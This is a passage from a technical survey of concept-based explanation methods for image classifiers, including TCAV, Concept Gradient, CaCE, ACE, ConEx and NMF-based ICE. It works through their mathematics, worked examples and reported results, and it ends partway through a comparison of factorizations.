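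For the four animals, g(z) = a_1·a_2 works as a concept model because it equals 1 for striped animals and −1 for plain ones. Its gradient is (a_2, a_1), which is (1, 1) at the tiger corner and (−1, −1) at the zebra corner, so the direction that increases stripes for one animal is opposite to the direction for the other. CG is 1 both for the tiger logit at the tiger corner and for the zebra logit at the zebra corner. If g is linear, its gradient is the same everywhere and CG always has the same sign as the concept sensitivity D(x), so the method agrees with TCAV.

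In a small synthetic test where the true effect of each concept was known, the mean squared error was 0.0036 for CG and 0.035 for the best CAV layer. Bai and colleagues then used the bird photos with 112 attributes and measured what share of the attributes present in a photo the method ranked in its top 30. A random ranking would place 27% of them there.

| Network | TCAV | Concept Gradient |
|---|---|---|
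| Inception v3 | 73% | 98% |
| ResNet-50 | 61% | 98% |
| VGG16 | 72% | 98% |

According to the paper's introduction, the advantage over the best CAV result is only 6%. The bird test also has the same weakness as the test for TCAR, because a method can score well by finding attributes that are present, whether or not the network relies on them. The synthetic test is better evidence because it compares the estimates with actual effects.

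CG also takes more work, because the analyst has to copy the original network, retrain its last layers to predict the concepts, and include more layers until the accuracy stops improving. A more flexible concept model can also use information that the original network does not use. Bai and colleagues warn that the gradients of the two models then no longer match, and they take this into account when choosing the layer.

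Correlated concepts also remain a problem. Suppose the output is x_0 + x_1, one concept is x_0, and the other is x_0 + 0.1x_1. The two concept gradients are 1 and about 1.09 when calculated separately, but −9 and 10 when calculated jointly, with each concept changing while the other stays fixed. On the bird photos, the joint version found only 31% of the attributes present, so Bai and colleagues recommend the separate version as closer to human judgment. That is a reason to prefer it for readable explanations, but a network's dependence on a concept need not match human judgment.

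A single direction is often enough to represent a concept. Linear classifiers for stripes were more than 96% accurate in every layer of ResNet-50 that Nicolson and colleagues tested, and those for shapes in Elements were more than 93% accurate. When one direction is not enough, accuracy on held-out images is usually low, so an analyst can detect the problem. The analyst can also narrow the concept. In the four-animal example, a relative CAV trained on zebras against cows is (0, −1), and a step along it raises the zebra logit. This CAV represents stripes on hoofed animals, which is enough for a question about zebras.

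### Layers and positions

A CAV belongs to one layer, but the analyst wants to know about the network. Nicolson and colleagues call two vectors consistent across layers if adding the first to the earlier layer's activation has exactly the same effect as adding the second to the later layer's activation, for every image. If F stands for the layers in between, the condition is

F(a + v_1) = F(a) + v_2 for every activation a

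A ReLU can violate the condition that adding v_1 to the input always adds the same v_2 to the output. Suppose v_1 adds 1 to a channel just before the ReLU. The output rises from 2 to 3 if the channel was at 2, but stays at 0 if it was at −3, so no fixed v_2 fits both cases. They also prove that, for differentiable F, the condition can hold only if F is the sum of a linear function and a function that repeats at intervals of v_1, which is very unlikely in a trained network.

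Nicolson and colleagues then used gradient descent to search for the best possible v_2 in ResNet-50, and even that vector had some error. Ordinary CAVs for stripes had more error than the optimized vector but less than CAVs from random images. The directions in two layers are therefore related but not equivalent, and the researchers suggest that they represent different components of the same concept.

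For someone reading TCAV scores, it matters more whether the layers agree on the sign of the effect than whether they agree exactly for every image, which is a very strict condition. In Elements, "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" in one layer and a negative one in the next. In ResNet-50, stripes raised the logits for "tiger" and "leopard" in a layer near the end, while earlier layers showed no sensitivity to them.

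To find out how common this is, the researchers defined a consistency score:

consistency = |2 · (share of layers with a TCAV score above neutral − 0.5)|

With four layers, consistency is 1 if all the layers agree on the sign, 0.5 if one disagrees and 0 if they split evenly. The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for a selection of 6 classes and 16 concepts in ResNet-50. The layers split evenly in only 5.5% of cases in Elements and 2.1% in ResNet-50. But consistency was 0.5 or less in 23% and 14% of cases, respectively, so an analyst who tests only one layer has a considerable chance of reporting a sign that differs in other layers.

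Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing CAVs for several layers, as Kim and colleagues did. The result is more credible if the layers agree, but it may be impossible to say anything definite if they don't. In the melanoma network, a ruler in the photo seemed to raise the melanoma logit in one layer and lower it in a later one, and the linear classifiers for the two layers differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point. Choosing the layer that gives the expected answer would defeat the purpose of the test, so the analyst should choose the layers before seeing the scores.

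Position in the image causes a similar difficulty. Nicolson and colleagues call a CAV spatially dependent if images with the concept in one place lie farther along it than images with the concept in another place. To detect this, they reshape the vector into its original h by w grid and calculate the length of the c values at each position. These lengths, called spatial norms, map where the CAV has influence.

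CAVs trained for "striped" on images with stripes only on the left had norms near zero on the right. Such a vector gives almost no information about stripes on the right. When the stripes were spread across the image, the average map of norms was uniform. Individual CAVs could still have larger norms at certain positions, but these differences canceled out over many runs.

Spatial dependence can also be useful. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on classes such as "striped triangles on the left" and learned separate CAVs for each side. For this class, "striped left" and "triangle left" scored high, while the scores for the right-side versions often did not differ significantly from neutral, correctly showing that position mattered to the network.

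In the melanoma example, the map for dark borders around the photo was strong mainly at the top, which suggested that the example images were unbalanced. Randomly flipping them made the CAV more accurate, but the map hardly changed.

### Small steps and real changes

Even a perfect vector for stripes would leave a gap between the derivative and the effect of real stripes. Suppose the vector moves only one coordinate, a, which measures the amount of stripes, and the zebra logit is

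a − max(0, a − 1)

The logit rises with a until a reaches 1 and then stays at 1. A typical zebra photo has a = 3, so its concept sensitivity is zero and it does not count toward the TCAV score. If all the zebra photos are like this, the score is 0. Yet the logit in this network depends only on the stripes, and removing them would lower it from 1 to 0.

The opposite error is also possible. If the second term were 2·max(0, a − 1), the logit would rise until a = 1 and then fall. A photo at a = 0.8 would have a positive sensitivity, but adding one unit of stripes would lower its logit from 0.8 to 0.2.

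A causal test changes the concept in the image and records what the network does. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of a concept C on a network's output f(I) for an image I as

CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

E is the average over images, and do(C = 1) means adding the concept to an image while keeping everything else the same. This differs from selecting images that already contain the concept, because those images usually differ in other ways too.

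The simplest test in "Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)" used pictures of a single bar. The network classified each bar as horizontal or vertical, and the concept was the bar's color, red or green. In one training set, 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical bars were red. The network still learned to ignore color. Its predictions did not change when the researchers recolored the bars, so the CaCE of color was zero, but the TCAV score for color was 1.0.

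They repeated the comparison with other proportions, and with photos of bathrooms and showers with an object pasted in. In both cases they knew the true effect because they could change the concept directly.

| Images | Concept present in each class | True effect | Estimated effect | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| Bars | 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.96 |
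| Bars | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Rooms | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| Rooms | 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.94 |
| Rooms | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 1.00 |

Goyal and colleagues conclude that TCAV overestimates the importance of correlated concepts. Most rows of the table do not prove this, because a large share of images and a small average change in the network's output can both be correct.

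The first row is more serious because color had no measurable effect. The high score has several possible explanations. A vector learned from correlated images may contain the bar's orientation as well as its color. The sensitivities may be positive but tiny, and the score does not reflect their size. If the output is a probability, it may barely change when the logit does. For example, a drop in the logit from 10 to 8 lowers the probability in a two-class network by only about 0.0003. The experiment shows that a high score can accompany a negligible effect, but not how much of the error comes from using a derivative.

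Such clean changes are rarely possible in real photos. Goyal and colleagues therefore used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a short code and generates images from it. Their network also takes the class and the concept as inputs, so it can generate two images from the same code, one with the concept and one without. The estimated effects in the table are averages over such pairs.

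A second version encodes a real photo and regenerates it with the concept reversed. In one example, a network was trained on photos in which most people with glasses were women. It gave a photo of a person with glasses an 88% probability of showing a woman, and it gave the regenerated photo without glasses a probability of 40%. The second version of the method was less accurate in the tests with known effects. For the bars with 99% and 50%, it estimated an effect of 0.04 instead of 0.39.

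The generator can also learn the correlations that the test is supposed to remove. If bicycles and cars often appear together, it may add a car when asked for a bicycle. Goyal and colleagues suggest two checks. Changing the class itself should have a large effect, and changing a meaningless random label should have almost none. On a set of colored digits, changing the class had an effect of 0.152, out of a maximum of about 0.2, and changing the random label had an effect of 0.003. An estimate can pass both checks and still be wrong, but failing them suggests that it is substantially wrong.

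A causal test therefore depends on images that differ only in the concept, as a good CAV does, but it needs no assumptions about directions, layers or small steps. An analyst without a suitable generator can instead move the activation a realistic distance along the CAV and recalculate the logit. This accounts for nonlinearity in the head's response but still relies on the CAV.

TCAV needs only example images and gradients, so an analyst can screen dozens of concepts and run the causal test on only a few. A high score supports a hypothesis about the network but doesn't prove it. Nicolson and colleagues describe problems that analysts should check for, but they do not advise against using CAVs. If stripes score high for "zebra" and editing them out of the photos lowers the zebra logit, the two results support each other. If the edit doesn't change the logit, that result should outweigh the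 score, as long as the edited photos still look like real animals and differ from the originals only in their stripes.

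## Finding concepts without labels by clustering image segments

A labeled CAV can only be used to test a concept that someone has already chosen. If an analyst tests stripes, dots and zigzags for the class "zebra", the scores don't measure the influence of grass. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) points out that the number of possible concepts is unlimited, each one needs hand-labeled examples, and people may choose the wrong ones to test. The paper introduces Automated Concept-based Explanations (ACE), which extracts candidate concepts from unlabeled pieces of a class's photos and then scores them.

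### From photos to clusters

Ghorbani and colleagues wanted the examples of a concept to be meaningful to people, similar to one another but different from examples of other concepts, and important for the prediction. They applied ACE to Inception-V3 using 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. The procedure has seven steps for each class.

1. Take 50 training images of the class.
2. Divide each image into segments three times, into 15, 50 and 80 pieces, with SLIC, a fast algorithm that groups similar neighboring pixels.
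3. Resize each segment to the network's input size, filling the empty area with gray.
4. Run each segment through the network as far as a late layer, "mixed_8", and record its activation.
5. Sort the activations into 25 clusters with k-means. This algorithm assigns each point to the nearest of 25 centers, moves each center to the mean of its points, and repeats.
6. Keep the 40 segments closest to each center, and drop clusters that are too small or come from too few images.
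7. Use the segments in each remaining cluster as concept images, and rank the clusters by TCAV score.

The three segment sizes capture textures, parts and whole objects. Ghorbani and colleagues measure the similarity of segments by the distance between their activations because earlier research found that this distance, in the final layers of large image networks, agrees well with human judgments. They chose the layer "mixed_8" as the best compromise between comparing textures and comparing objects.

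Step 6 removes most of the segments. The 50 images yield up to 7,250 segments, and at most 25 · 40 = 1,000 (14%) remain. A cluster is kept if it meets any of three conditions: its segments come from more than half of the images, they come from more than a quarter of the images and number more than 50, or they number more than 100. (These sizes must refer to the clusters before trimming, because a trimmed cluster has at most 40 segments.) For example, the rule removes a cluster of grass segments that all come from one photo of a police van.

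The results depend on the choice of clustering algorithm. Affinity propagation, which determines the number of clusters automatically, typically produced 30 to 70 clusters, so a second round of clustering was needed to merge them. Huang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) built *ConceptExplainer*, an interactive tool based on ACE that lets users change the settings and groups similar concepts from different classes. For example, "white fur" appeared for both white wolves and Samoyeds, a breed of white dog, which suggests one reason a network might confuse them.

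### Whether people recognize the concepts

In the first of two tests with people, about 30 participants saw six images at a time and picked the one that didn't belong. Fifteen questions used ACE's concepts and fifteen used hand-labeled concepts from the Broden collection. Participants answered 99% of the ACE questions correctly and 97% of the others, an average difference of 0.3 questions out of 15. The result shows that the clusters were as coherent as the hand-labeled sets, but the difference is too small to show that they were better. ACE also kept only the segments closest to each cluster's center, which makes the odd one out easier to spot.

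In the second test, 30 participants chose between four segments of one concept and four random segments from the same class. They picked the concept segments as the more meaningful set 95.6% of the time, then described them in one word. On average, 56% used the most common word or a synonym, and the two most common words covered 77% of the descriptions. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". People could see that the segments belonged together, but they didn't fully agree on what the segments had in common.

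Ghorbani and colleagues report that ACE also produced a few incoherent clusters, though never among a class's five most important ones. It also produced some apparent duplicates. For example, wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces formed three separate concepts with similarly high scores. The network may represent these surfaces differently, or the algorithm may have split one concept into three.

In the reviews NeurIPS published for *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019), one reviewer objected more generally that segmentation algorithms can extract garbage and that nobody can debug a model with bad concepts, so the method should assist human experts instead of replacing them. The reviewer also found the desired properties ill-defined because cars, for example, are a meaningful concept but can look very different from one another.

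### Adding, removing and rearranging concepts

To test whether the top concepts affect the network's predictions, Ghorbani and colleagues took 1,000 validation images and assigned each segment to the most similar concept. They then revealed or removed the concepts in order of importance. With only the top five concepts visible, the network reached about 80% of its original accuracy. When they removed the top five, it misclassified more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly.

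Part of such a drop can come from the removal itself. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, report that ResNets tend to classify a photo as a maze or a crossword when small square patches are missing. In their tests, removing patches at random lowered accuracy faster than removing the most important regions first, because scattered holes look more like a maze than one large hole does. Ghorbani and colleagues compared their results with random and reversed orders, but this does not fully solve the problem, since the order also changes the shape of the holes.

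Ghorbani and colleagues also tested whether the network could recognize a class when its concepts were not in their usual arrangement. They pasted examples of the class's four most important concepts at random places on a blank image, and made 100 such images per class. The network classified more than 80% of these images correctly for 20 of the classes, including "zebra", and more than 40% for over half of the classes. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would get 0.1% right. For many classes, then, the parts were often enough without the shape of the whole object, which agrees with the bias toward texture that Hermann and colleagues measured. Accuracy was lower for the other classes, nearly half, so arrangement may still matter for them.

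### Jerseys in basketball photos

For the class "basketball", the most important concept was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training images they inspected, so a network can do well on such photos by recognizing jerseys. An analyst using labeled CAVs would have discovered this only by thinking of jerseys and collecting pictures of them.

Other results were closer to expectations. The word "Police" mattered for police vans, but the asphalt under them did not. For carousels, the lights were more important than the seats. All these rankings rely on TCAV scores and share their weaknesses. The jersey finding is a good hypothesis about the network, and editing the jerseys out of the photos would test it.

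### What the clusters lose

Later researchers objected to nearly every step of ACE. A resized segment on a gray background is unlike any photo in the network's training data. Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023) add in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* that resizing can distort a segment's proportions and discards its original scale. Fel and colleagues warn that the fill color can bias the explanation. For instance, if the classifier in step 7 compares gray-padded segments with ordinary photos, the resulting CAV could partly represent the gray border.

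The segmentation algorithm also does not use the network, so it may split a pattern that the network treats as a unit, or join two that the network treats separately.

K-means assigns each segment to only one cluster, as Fel and colleagues note. A segment showing a zebra's leg could be an example of "stripes" or of "leg", but it cannot count as both. Segmenting at three sizes helps somewhat, because the same pixels can belong to "stripes" in a small segment and to "leg" in a larger one. But each segment is either fully in a cluster or not in it, so a faint example of stripes counts as much as a strong one.

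Zhang and colleagues focus on the information this method loses by discarding some segments and by ignoring how each remaining segment differs from its cluster's center. Suppose a center is at (2, 2), a segment in that cluster has the activation (4, 1), and a class's logit is a_1 − a_2. The segment's logit is 3 but the center's is 0, so an explanation that keeps only the cluster loses everything that raised the logit.

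ACE has no step that turns its clusters back into a prediction, so an analyst can't measure how large this loss is for a whole image. High TCAV scores do not help. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that ten concepts can all score high and still be far from sufficient to explain the predictions. They propose measuring sufficiency with a completeness score:

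completeness = (accuracy using only the concept scores − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the original network − accuracy of guessing)

To compute the first term, they train a small network that maps the concept scores back to the layer's activation, and then apply the original classifier head to its output.

Their example of an incomplete set is all but one of the inputs to a model that outputs yes when an odd number of its inputs are on. If each input is independently on half the time, someone who knows only the inputs in that set can only guess the output, so the set's completeness is 0. Adding the last input raises it to 1. The example also shows that a concept's importance can depend on which other concepts are in the set, which a separate score for each concept does not capture.

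ACE also scores concepts only for whole classes, not for single images. When Vielhaben and colleagues compared several methods by removing each image's most relevant concepts first, they therefore had to rank ACE's concepts by their class-wide TCAV scores.

This may limit how much ACE helps people. Fel and colleagues had participants study a model's predictions with or without explanations and then predict its answers for new images. The score is the accuracy of participants who saw explanations divided by that of participants who did not, so a score above 1 means the explanations helped. The table compares ACE with Grad-CAM, a heatmap method related to class activation maps.

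| Task | ACE | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves, with a biased model | 1.15 | 1.34 |
| Leaves that non-experts find hard to tell apart | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| Red foxes and kit foxes, with complex errors | 0.78 | 0.90 |

ACE helped in the first two tasks, but less than the heatmaps did. In the third, none of the methods that Fel and colleagues tested worked better than giving no explanation. People may therefore be able to name the concepts a method finds without understanding the model any better than they would with a heatmap.

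To address the loss of information, Zhang and colleagues used positions in the feature map instead of image segments, and matrix factorization instead of clustering. The network then processes only whole photos, and each position can contain several concepts in different amounts. The analyst can use those amounts to approximately reconstruct the activation.

### ConEx: named regions instead of clusters

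Some recent work still builds vectors from image regions. ConEx, by Elisha and colleagues, replaces ACE's anonymous segments with regions that match a written description. It uses the language model GPT-4o to list visible attributes of each class, such as "red shoulder patches" for the red-winged blackbird. It then searches the class's photos for these attributes with GroundedSAM, a model that outlines whatever a phrase describes. An attribute is kept only if it appears in at least 15% of the photos and passes a test of overlap with the outlined object, which uses a 20% threshold. This left 3,602 concepts for ImageNet.

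ConEx also avoids ACE's gray padding by using layer masking, a technique by Balasubramanian and Feizi that carries both the image and a mask of the wanted region through the network. At each layer, it sets values outside the mask to zero. It fills the area just beyond the region's edge with averages of neighboring values, so that the network doesn't react to an artificial border. With this technique, a ResNet-50 kept more than 70% accuracy on ImageNet when up to half of each image was removed in small patches. Elisha and colleagues apply the padding only at the first layer, to preserve the outlines of small parts such as beaks.

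The CAV is the difference between the mean activations of 100 regions with the concept and 100 regions with other concepts. To locate the concept in a new photo, ConEx averages the CAV over positions, leaving one value per channel, and takes its dot product with the activation at each position. This gives a map, which ConEx multiplies by a measure of how much each position contributed to the class's score. The final heatmap combines the maps for all the class's concepts, weighting each by how far the class's probability falls when the concept's region is set to zero.

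Elisha and colleagues compared ConEx with ACE, with MCD from Vielhaben and colleagues, and with ICE, the factorization framework of Zhang and colleagues. The table gives results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The first two columns summarize the network's performance as the researchers revealed or removed concepts in order of importance. The third column gives the average cosine similarity between a concept's vector and new examples of that concept.

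| Method | Revealing concepts (higher is better) | Removing concepts (lower is better) | Similarity to new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 44.9 | 10.8 | 0.53 |
| ICE | 43.7 | 11.3 | 0.49 |
| MCD | 48.2 | 9.6 | 0.56 |
| ConEx | 51.2 | 8.7 | 0.68 |

ConEx did best on all three tests. But the comparison may favor it, because the first two tests hide regions outlined by a segmentation model, and the third uses a measure that Elisha and colleagues designed. A more controlled test built ConEx's vectors from whole photos instead of regions and changed nothing else. The similarity to new examples, averaged over three CNNs, fell from 0.68 to 0.59. This supports the use of precise regions, but the version with whole photos still scored above ACE, so the regions explain only part of ConEx's advantage over ACE.

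In one study, 58 people were shown photos with one concept highlighted and tried to pick the matching concept from five candidates. They were right 72% of the time with ConEx, 58% with ACE and 34% with MCD. They also found 70% of ConEx's concepts recognizable, compared with 50% of ACE's. The study did not include ICE, so it does not show whether people understand named regions better than the concepts ICE finds by factorization.

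ConEx gains this clarity but is less able than ACE to find unexpected concepts, because it takes its concepts from a language model's description of the class rather than from patterns in the network's activations. Elisha and colleagues warn that the language model's biases may carry over into the explanations. The overlap test also favors concepts that lie on the object. A jersey covers almost none of a basketball's outline, so ConEx could easily discard the jersey concept, which ACE ranked first.

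## How non-negative concept activation vectors are computed and used

Invertible Concept-based Explanation (ICE), a framework by Zhang and colleagues, finds concepts in the network's activations using non-negative matrix factorization (NMF). NMF approximates a table of non-negative numbers as the product of two smaller non-negative tables.

NMF is older than its use on neural networks. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes how researchers apply it to aerial images that record many wavelengths of light for each patch of ground. A patch may contain several materials, and its spectrum is roughly the sum of their spectra, weighted by their amounts. NMF estimates the materials' spectra and amounts together. A feature map has the same form, with channels in place of wavelengths.

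### One table for a whole class

The analyst starts with photos of one class. Fel and colleagues, whose method CRAFT also uses NMF, take every photo that the network assigns to the class, whatever its true label. They want to explain the model rather than the labels, and leaving out the model's mistakes could hide a bias.

ICE stacks the positions of all the photos' feature maps into a matrix V, with one row per position and one column per channel. At the last feature map of ResNet-50, 500 photos give 24,500 rows and 2,048 columns. ICE then looks for r concepts such that

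V = SP + U, with S ≥ 0 and P ≥ 0

Each of the r rows of P is a non-negative concept activation vector (NCAV), with one entry per channel. S has a row for each position and a column for each concept, and its entries are the concept scores. U is the residual, which can have either sign. For a single position with scores s_1 to s_r and NCAVs p_1 to p_r, the equation becomes

activation = s_1·p_1 + s_2·p_2 + … + s_r·p_r + residual

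With 500 photos and r = 10, S and P together contain 265,480 numbers, while V contains about 50 million. S and P can therefore approximate V well only if the same patterns recur at many positions.

Because no score or NCAV entry is negative, a position contains some amount of a concept or none, and one concept can't cancel part of another. Fu and colleagues illustrated this by factorizing 13,232 photos of faces into 49 components. The components were parts of faces, and each face was a sum of a few of them.

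The non-negativity constraint is also why ICE needs activations taken after a ReLU. SP has no negative entries, so it can approximate a negative activation only as zero, and the whole value would stay in the residual.

The rows of V do not record where in the photo they came from, and reordering them leaves the best P unchanged. Fel and colleagues object that ICE finds localized concepts, so that grass at the bottom of a photo and grass at the top count as two concepts. This doesn't follow from the factorization, and ICE would separate the two only if the network's own activations for them differed.

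### Fitting the concepts

ICE chooses S and P to make the squared error ‖V − SP‖² small, which is the sum of the squared entries of U. A standard method comes from Lee and Seung, in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*. It starts with positive numbers in both matrices and alternates between two updates:

P_kj ← P_kj · (SᵀV)_kj / (SᵀSP)_kj

S_ik ← S_ik · (VPᵀ)_ik / (SPPᵀ)_ik

The superscript ᵀ means that a matrix's rows and columns are swapped. In the first update, the numerator adds up the actual activations in channel j, weighted by the scores of concept k. The denominator does the same with the rebuilt activations SP. If the rebuilt values are too small, the ratio is above 1 and the entry grows, and if they are too large, it shrinks. If SP equals V, every ratio is 1 and nothing changes. Multiplying a non-negative entry by a non-negative ratio cannot make it negative, so the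 updates need no separate step to enforce the constraint.

Lee and Seung show that the update is a form of gradient descent. The gradient of half the squared error with respect to P is SᵀSP − SᵀV. Multiplying each entry of this gradient by its own step size, P_kj / (SᵀSP)_kj, and subtracting the result from P gives the first formula. Gradient descent can overshoot when its steps are not small, as here, but Lee and Seung proved that neither update increases the error.

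The updates may still stop short of the best factorization. Finding the best P with S fixed is a convex problem, so any local minimum is also a global one, and the same holds for finding S with P fixed. The problem is not convex when both are free, and different starting values can lead to different results. *An Exterior Method for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Lu, Monsoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that NMF is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient algorithm that always finds the best answer.

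They also found multiplicative updates slow. On a dataset of face images with r = 20, a gradient-based version took 427 seconds to reach the target error, an older method that updates one column at a time took 333, and their own method took 246. Their method starts from the best factorization without the sign constraint and rotates it toward non-negative values.

### Scoring a new photo

For a new photo, ICE keeps P fixed and solves only for S. This non-negative least squares problem has a single solution as long as no NCAV is a weighted sum of the others. Because P is fixed, each concept is the same vector in every photo.

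Suppose a layer has three channels, the NCAVs are (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2), and a position has the activation (4, 2, 0). The correct scores are 2 and 0. Starting from scores of 1 and 1, the update for S gives:

| Updates | Score of concept 1 | Score of concept 2 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 8.00 |
| 1 | 1.67 | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 1.92 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 1.96 | 0.14 | 0.09 |

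Each update multiplies the second score by a positive number, so the score gets closer to zero but never reaches it. Progress also slows as the ratio approaches 1. Other solvers can set a score to exactly zero.

### From concept scores to the logit

If the cut comes after the last feature map, the head of ResNet-50 consists of average pooling and a dense layer. Let GAP stand for the average over positions, w for the list of weights that the dense layer uses for the class, and b for the class's constant. With V, S and U now containing only the rows of one photo, the logit is

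GAP(V)w + b = GAP(SP + U)w + b = GAP(S)Pw + GAP(U)w + b

The last step works because P is the same at every position, so averaging the rows of SP gives the same result as averaging the scores and then multiplying by P.

Each entry of Pw is the dot product of one concept's NCAV with the class weights, and is that concept's importance for the class. GAP(S) contains each concept's average score in the photo. Multiplying a concept's average score by its importance gives its contribution to the logit. The term GAP(U)w is the part of the logit not explained by the concepts.

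An importance is like the concept sensitivity D(x), except that the step adds the NCAV to every position at once and the NCAV is not first scaled to length one. ICE keeps the size and sign of each importance, whereas a TCAV score would reduce it to 0 or 1. An importance can be negative even though the NCAV has no negative entries, because class weights can be negative.

Setting a concept's scores to zero removes it and lowers the rebuilt logit by exactly the concept's contribution. Some tests remove concepts one at a time and record how the logit falls. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) uses the additivity of the contributions to prove that, at this layer, no order of removal does better in such a test than going from the largest contribution to the smallest.

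A concept's importance, unlike its contribution, depends on the arbitrary scale of its NCAV. Halving an NCAV and doubling its scores leaves SP and the contribution unchanged but halves the importance. Ranking concepts by importance is therefore meaningful only if all the NCAVs have the same length or are scaled by some other common rule.

### A worked example with four positions

Suppose a photo has four positions, the NCAVs are again (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2), the class weights are w = (1, 1, −1), and b = 0. The importances are

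2·1 + 1·1 + 0·(−1) = 3 for concept 1

0·1 + 1·1 + 2·(−1) = −1 for concept 2

so concept 2 counts against the class. The last column of the table multiplies the scores at each position by these importances and adds the results.

| Position | Scores | Rebuilt activation | Scores times importances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | (2, 1, 0) | 3 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | (0, 1, 2) | −1 |
| 3 | 1, 1 | (2, 2, 2) | 2 |
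| 4 | 2, 0 | (4, 2, 0) | 6 |
| Average | 1, 0.5 | (2, 1.5, 1) | 2.5 |

Concept 1 contributes 1·3 = 3 to the logit and concept 2 contributes 0.5·(−1) = −0.5, for a total of 2.5. Applying the class weights to the average activation also gives 2 + 1.5 − 1 = 2.5.

Now suppose the actual activation at position 4 is (4.4, 1.2, 0.4). The residual there is then (0.4, −0.8, 0.4). It is perpendicular to both NCAVs, so changing the scores can't reduce it, and the best scores are still 2 and 0. The residual changes the logit by (0.4 − 0.8 − 0.4)/4 = −0.2. The true logit is therefore 2.3, and the explanation's value of 2.5 is 8.7% too high.

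The residual makes up only about 2% of the sum of squared activations in this photo, yet it causes an error of almost 9% in the logit. The fit minimizes the error in the activations and doesn't use the class weights, so a small residual in a channel with a large weight can change the logit more than a large residual in a channel whose weight is near zero.

### Earlier layers

At earlier layers, where the rate varies from photo to photo, Zhang and colleagues use its average as the importance.

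An average can misrepresent individual photos. Take a layer with a single channel a, an NCAV equal to 1, so that the score is a itself, and the logit

2·max(0, a − 1) − a

The rate is −1 if a is below 1 and +1 if it is above. For five photos with a at 0.5, 1.5, 2, 3 and 4, the average rate, used as the concept's importance, is 0.6. Multiplying it by the score gives a contribution of 0.3 for the first photo, whose actual logit is −0.5, and 1.8 for the fourth, whose actual logit is 1. The logit therefore no longer splits exactly into one term per concept, but the analyst can still run the rebuilt activations SP through the whole head and compare the result with the original logit.

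Fel and colleagues add that gradients become noisier the farther the layer is from the output, which makes the averages less reliable. However, they argue that a network gradually merges the activations of a class to separate the classes at the end, so concepts that are distinct in an earlier layer can become a single uninterpretable vector in the last layer.

### Heatmaps and prototype photos

P and S are hard to interpret as numbers, so ICE presents them as pictures. The scores of one concept in one photo form a 7 by 7 grid, which ICE enlarges to the size of the photo to make a heatmap for the concept. If the four positions in the worked example form a square, the heatmap for concept 1 is brightest at the lower right and dark at the upper right, where the score is zero.

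To show what a concept looks like in general, ICE displays prototypes, the photos in which the concept scores highest, and marks the relevant regions with the heatmap. A person viewing them might name the concept "stripes". The name isn't used in the calculation, so a wrong name doesn't change the logit.

A global explanation of a class consists of each NCAV's prototypes and importance. A local explanation of the prediction for a single photo adds that photo's heatmaps and concept contributions. The two explanations can differ considerably. In the worked example, concept 1 has an importance of 3 but would contribute nothing to a photo that did not contain it.

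Without the importance scores, the concepts would only describe the activations. Fel, Boutin and colleagues give the example that grass in photos of St. Bernard dogs may be needed to rebuild the activations but not to recognize the dog.

They also show how contributions to single predictions can help explain mistakes. After applying NMF to a network's penultimate layer, they grouped the photos of each class by their most important concept. Peel texture was the most important concept in 90% of the "lemon" photos. Where a pile of round, yellow objects mattered most, the network classified only 40% of the photos correctly. The network also mistook a photo of an orange, whose peel has a similar texture, for a lemon. Global importances alone would not have separated these cases.

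### K-means, PCA and NMF

ICE can use other factorizations in place of NMF. Lee and Seung observed that clustering and principal component analysis (PCA) also factorize a data matrix, under different constraints. Fel, Boutin and colleagues apply this idea to concept methods. Each method minimizes ‖V − SP‖², and they differ only in their constraints on S and P.

**K-means**, the clustering algorithm in ACE, requires each row of S to contain a single 1 and otherwise zeros, so it represents each position by one cluster center. For the four positions in the worked example, without the residual, the best two centers are (3, 1.5, 0) for positions 1 and 4 and (1, 1.5, 2) for positions 2 and 3. Position 4 has twice as much of concept 1 as position 1, but k-means treats them as identical. Position 3 contains both concepts but can belong to only one cluster. Applying the class weights to the four positions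 should give 3, −1, 2 and 6, but applying them to the centers gives 4.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 4.5, so concept 2 no longer seems to count against the class.

**PCA** requires the rows of P to be perpendicular and of length one, but allows negative numbers in both matrices. It achieves the smallest possible squared error for any given r. Without subtracting the mean first, PCA rebuilds the four positions perfectly from the directions (0.81, 0.53, 0.24) and (−0.42, 0.23, 0.88). Position 1 then has scores of 2.16 and −0.60. Its third channel is zero only because 0.53 from the first direction cancels −0.53 from the second. A score of −0.60 is hard to interpret as the amount of a concept in part of a photo.

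NMF allows several concepts to be present at a position in different amounts, but they cannot cancel each other out. Unlike PCA, it also lets NCAVs point in similar directions, so two concepts that share many channels, such as fur and grass, can each have their own vector.

Fel, Boutin and colleagues compared the three on the last layer of several networks. The table gives their results for ResNet-50, averaged over ten ImageNet classes. Instability measures how much the vectors change when extracted from different subsets of the photos.

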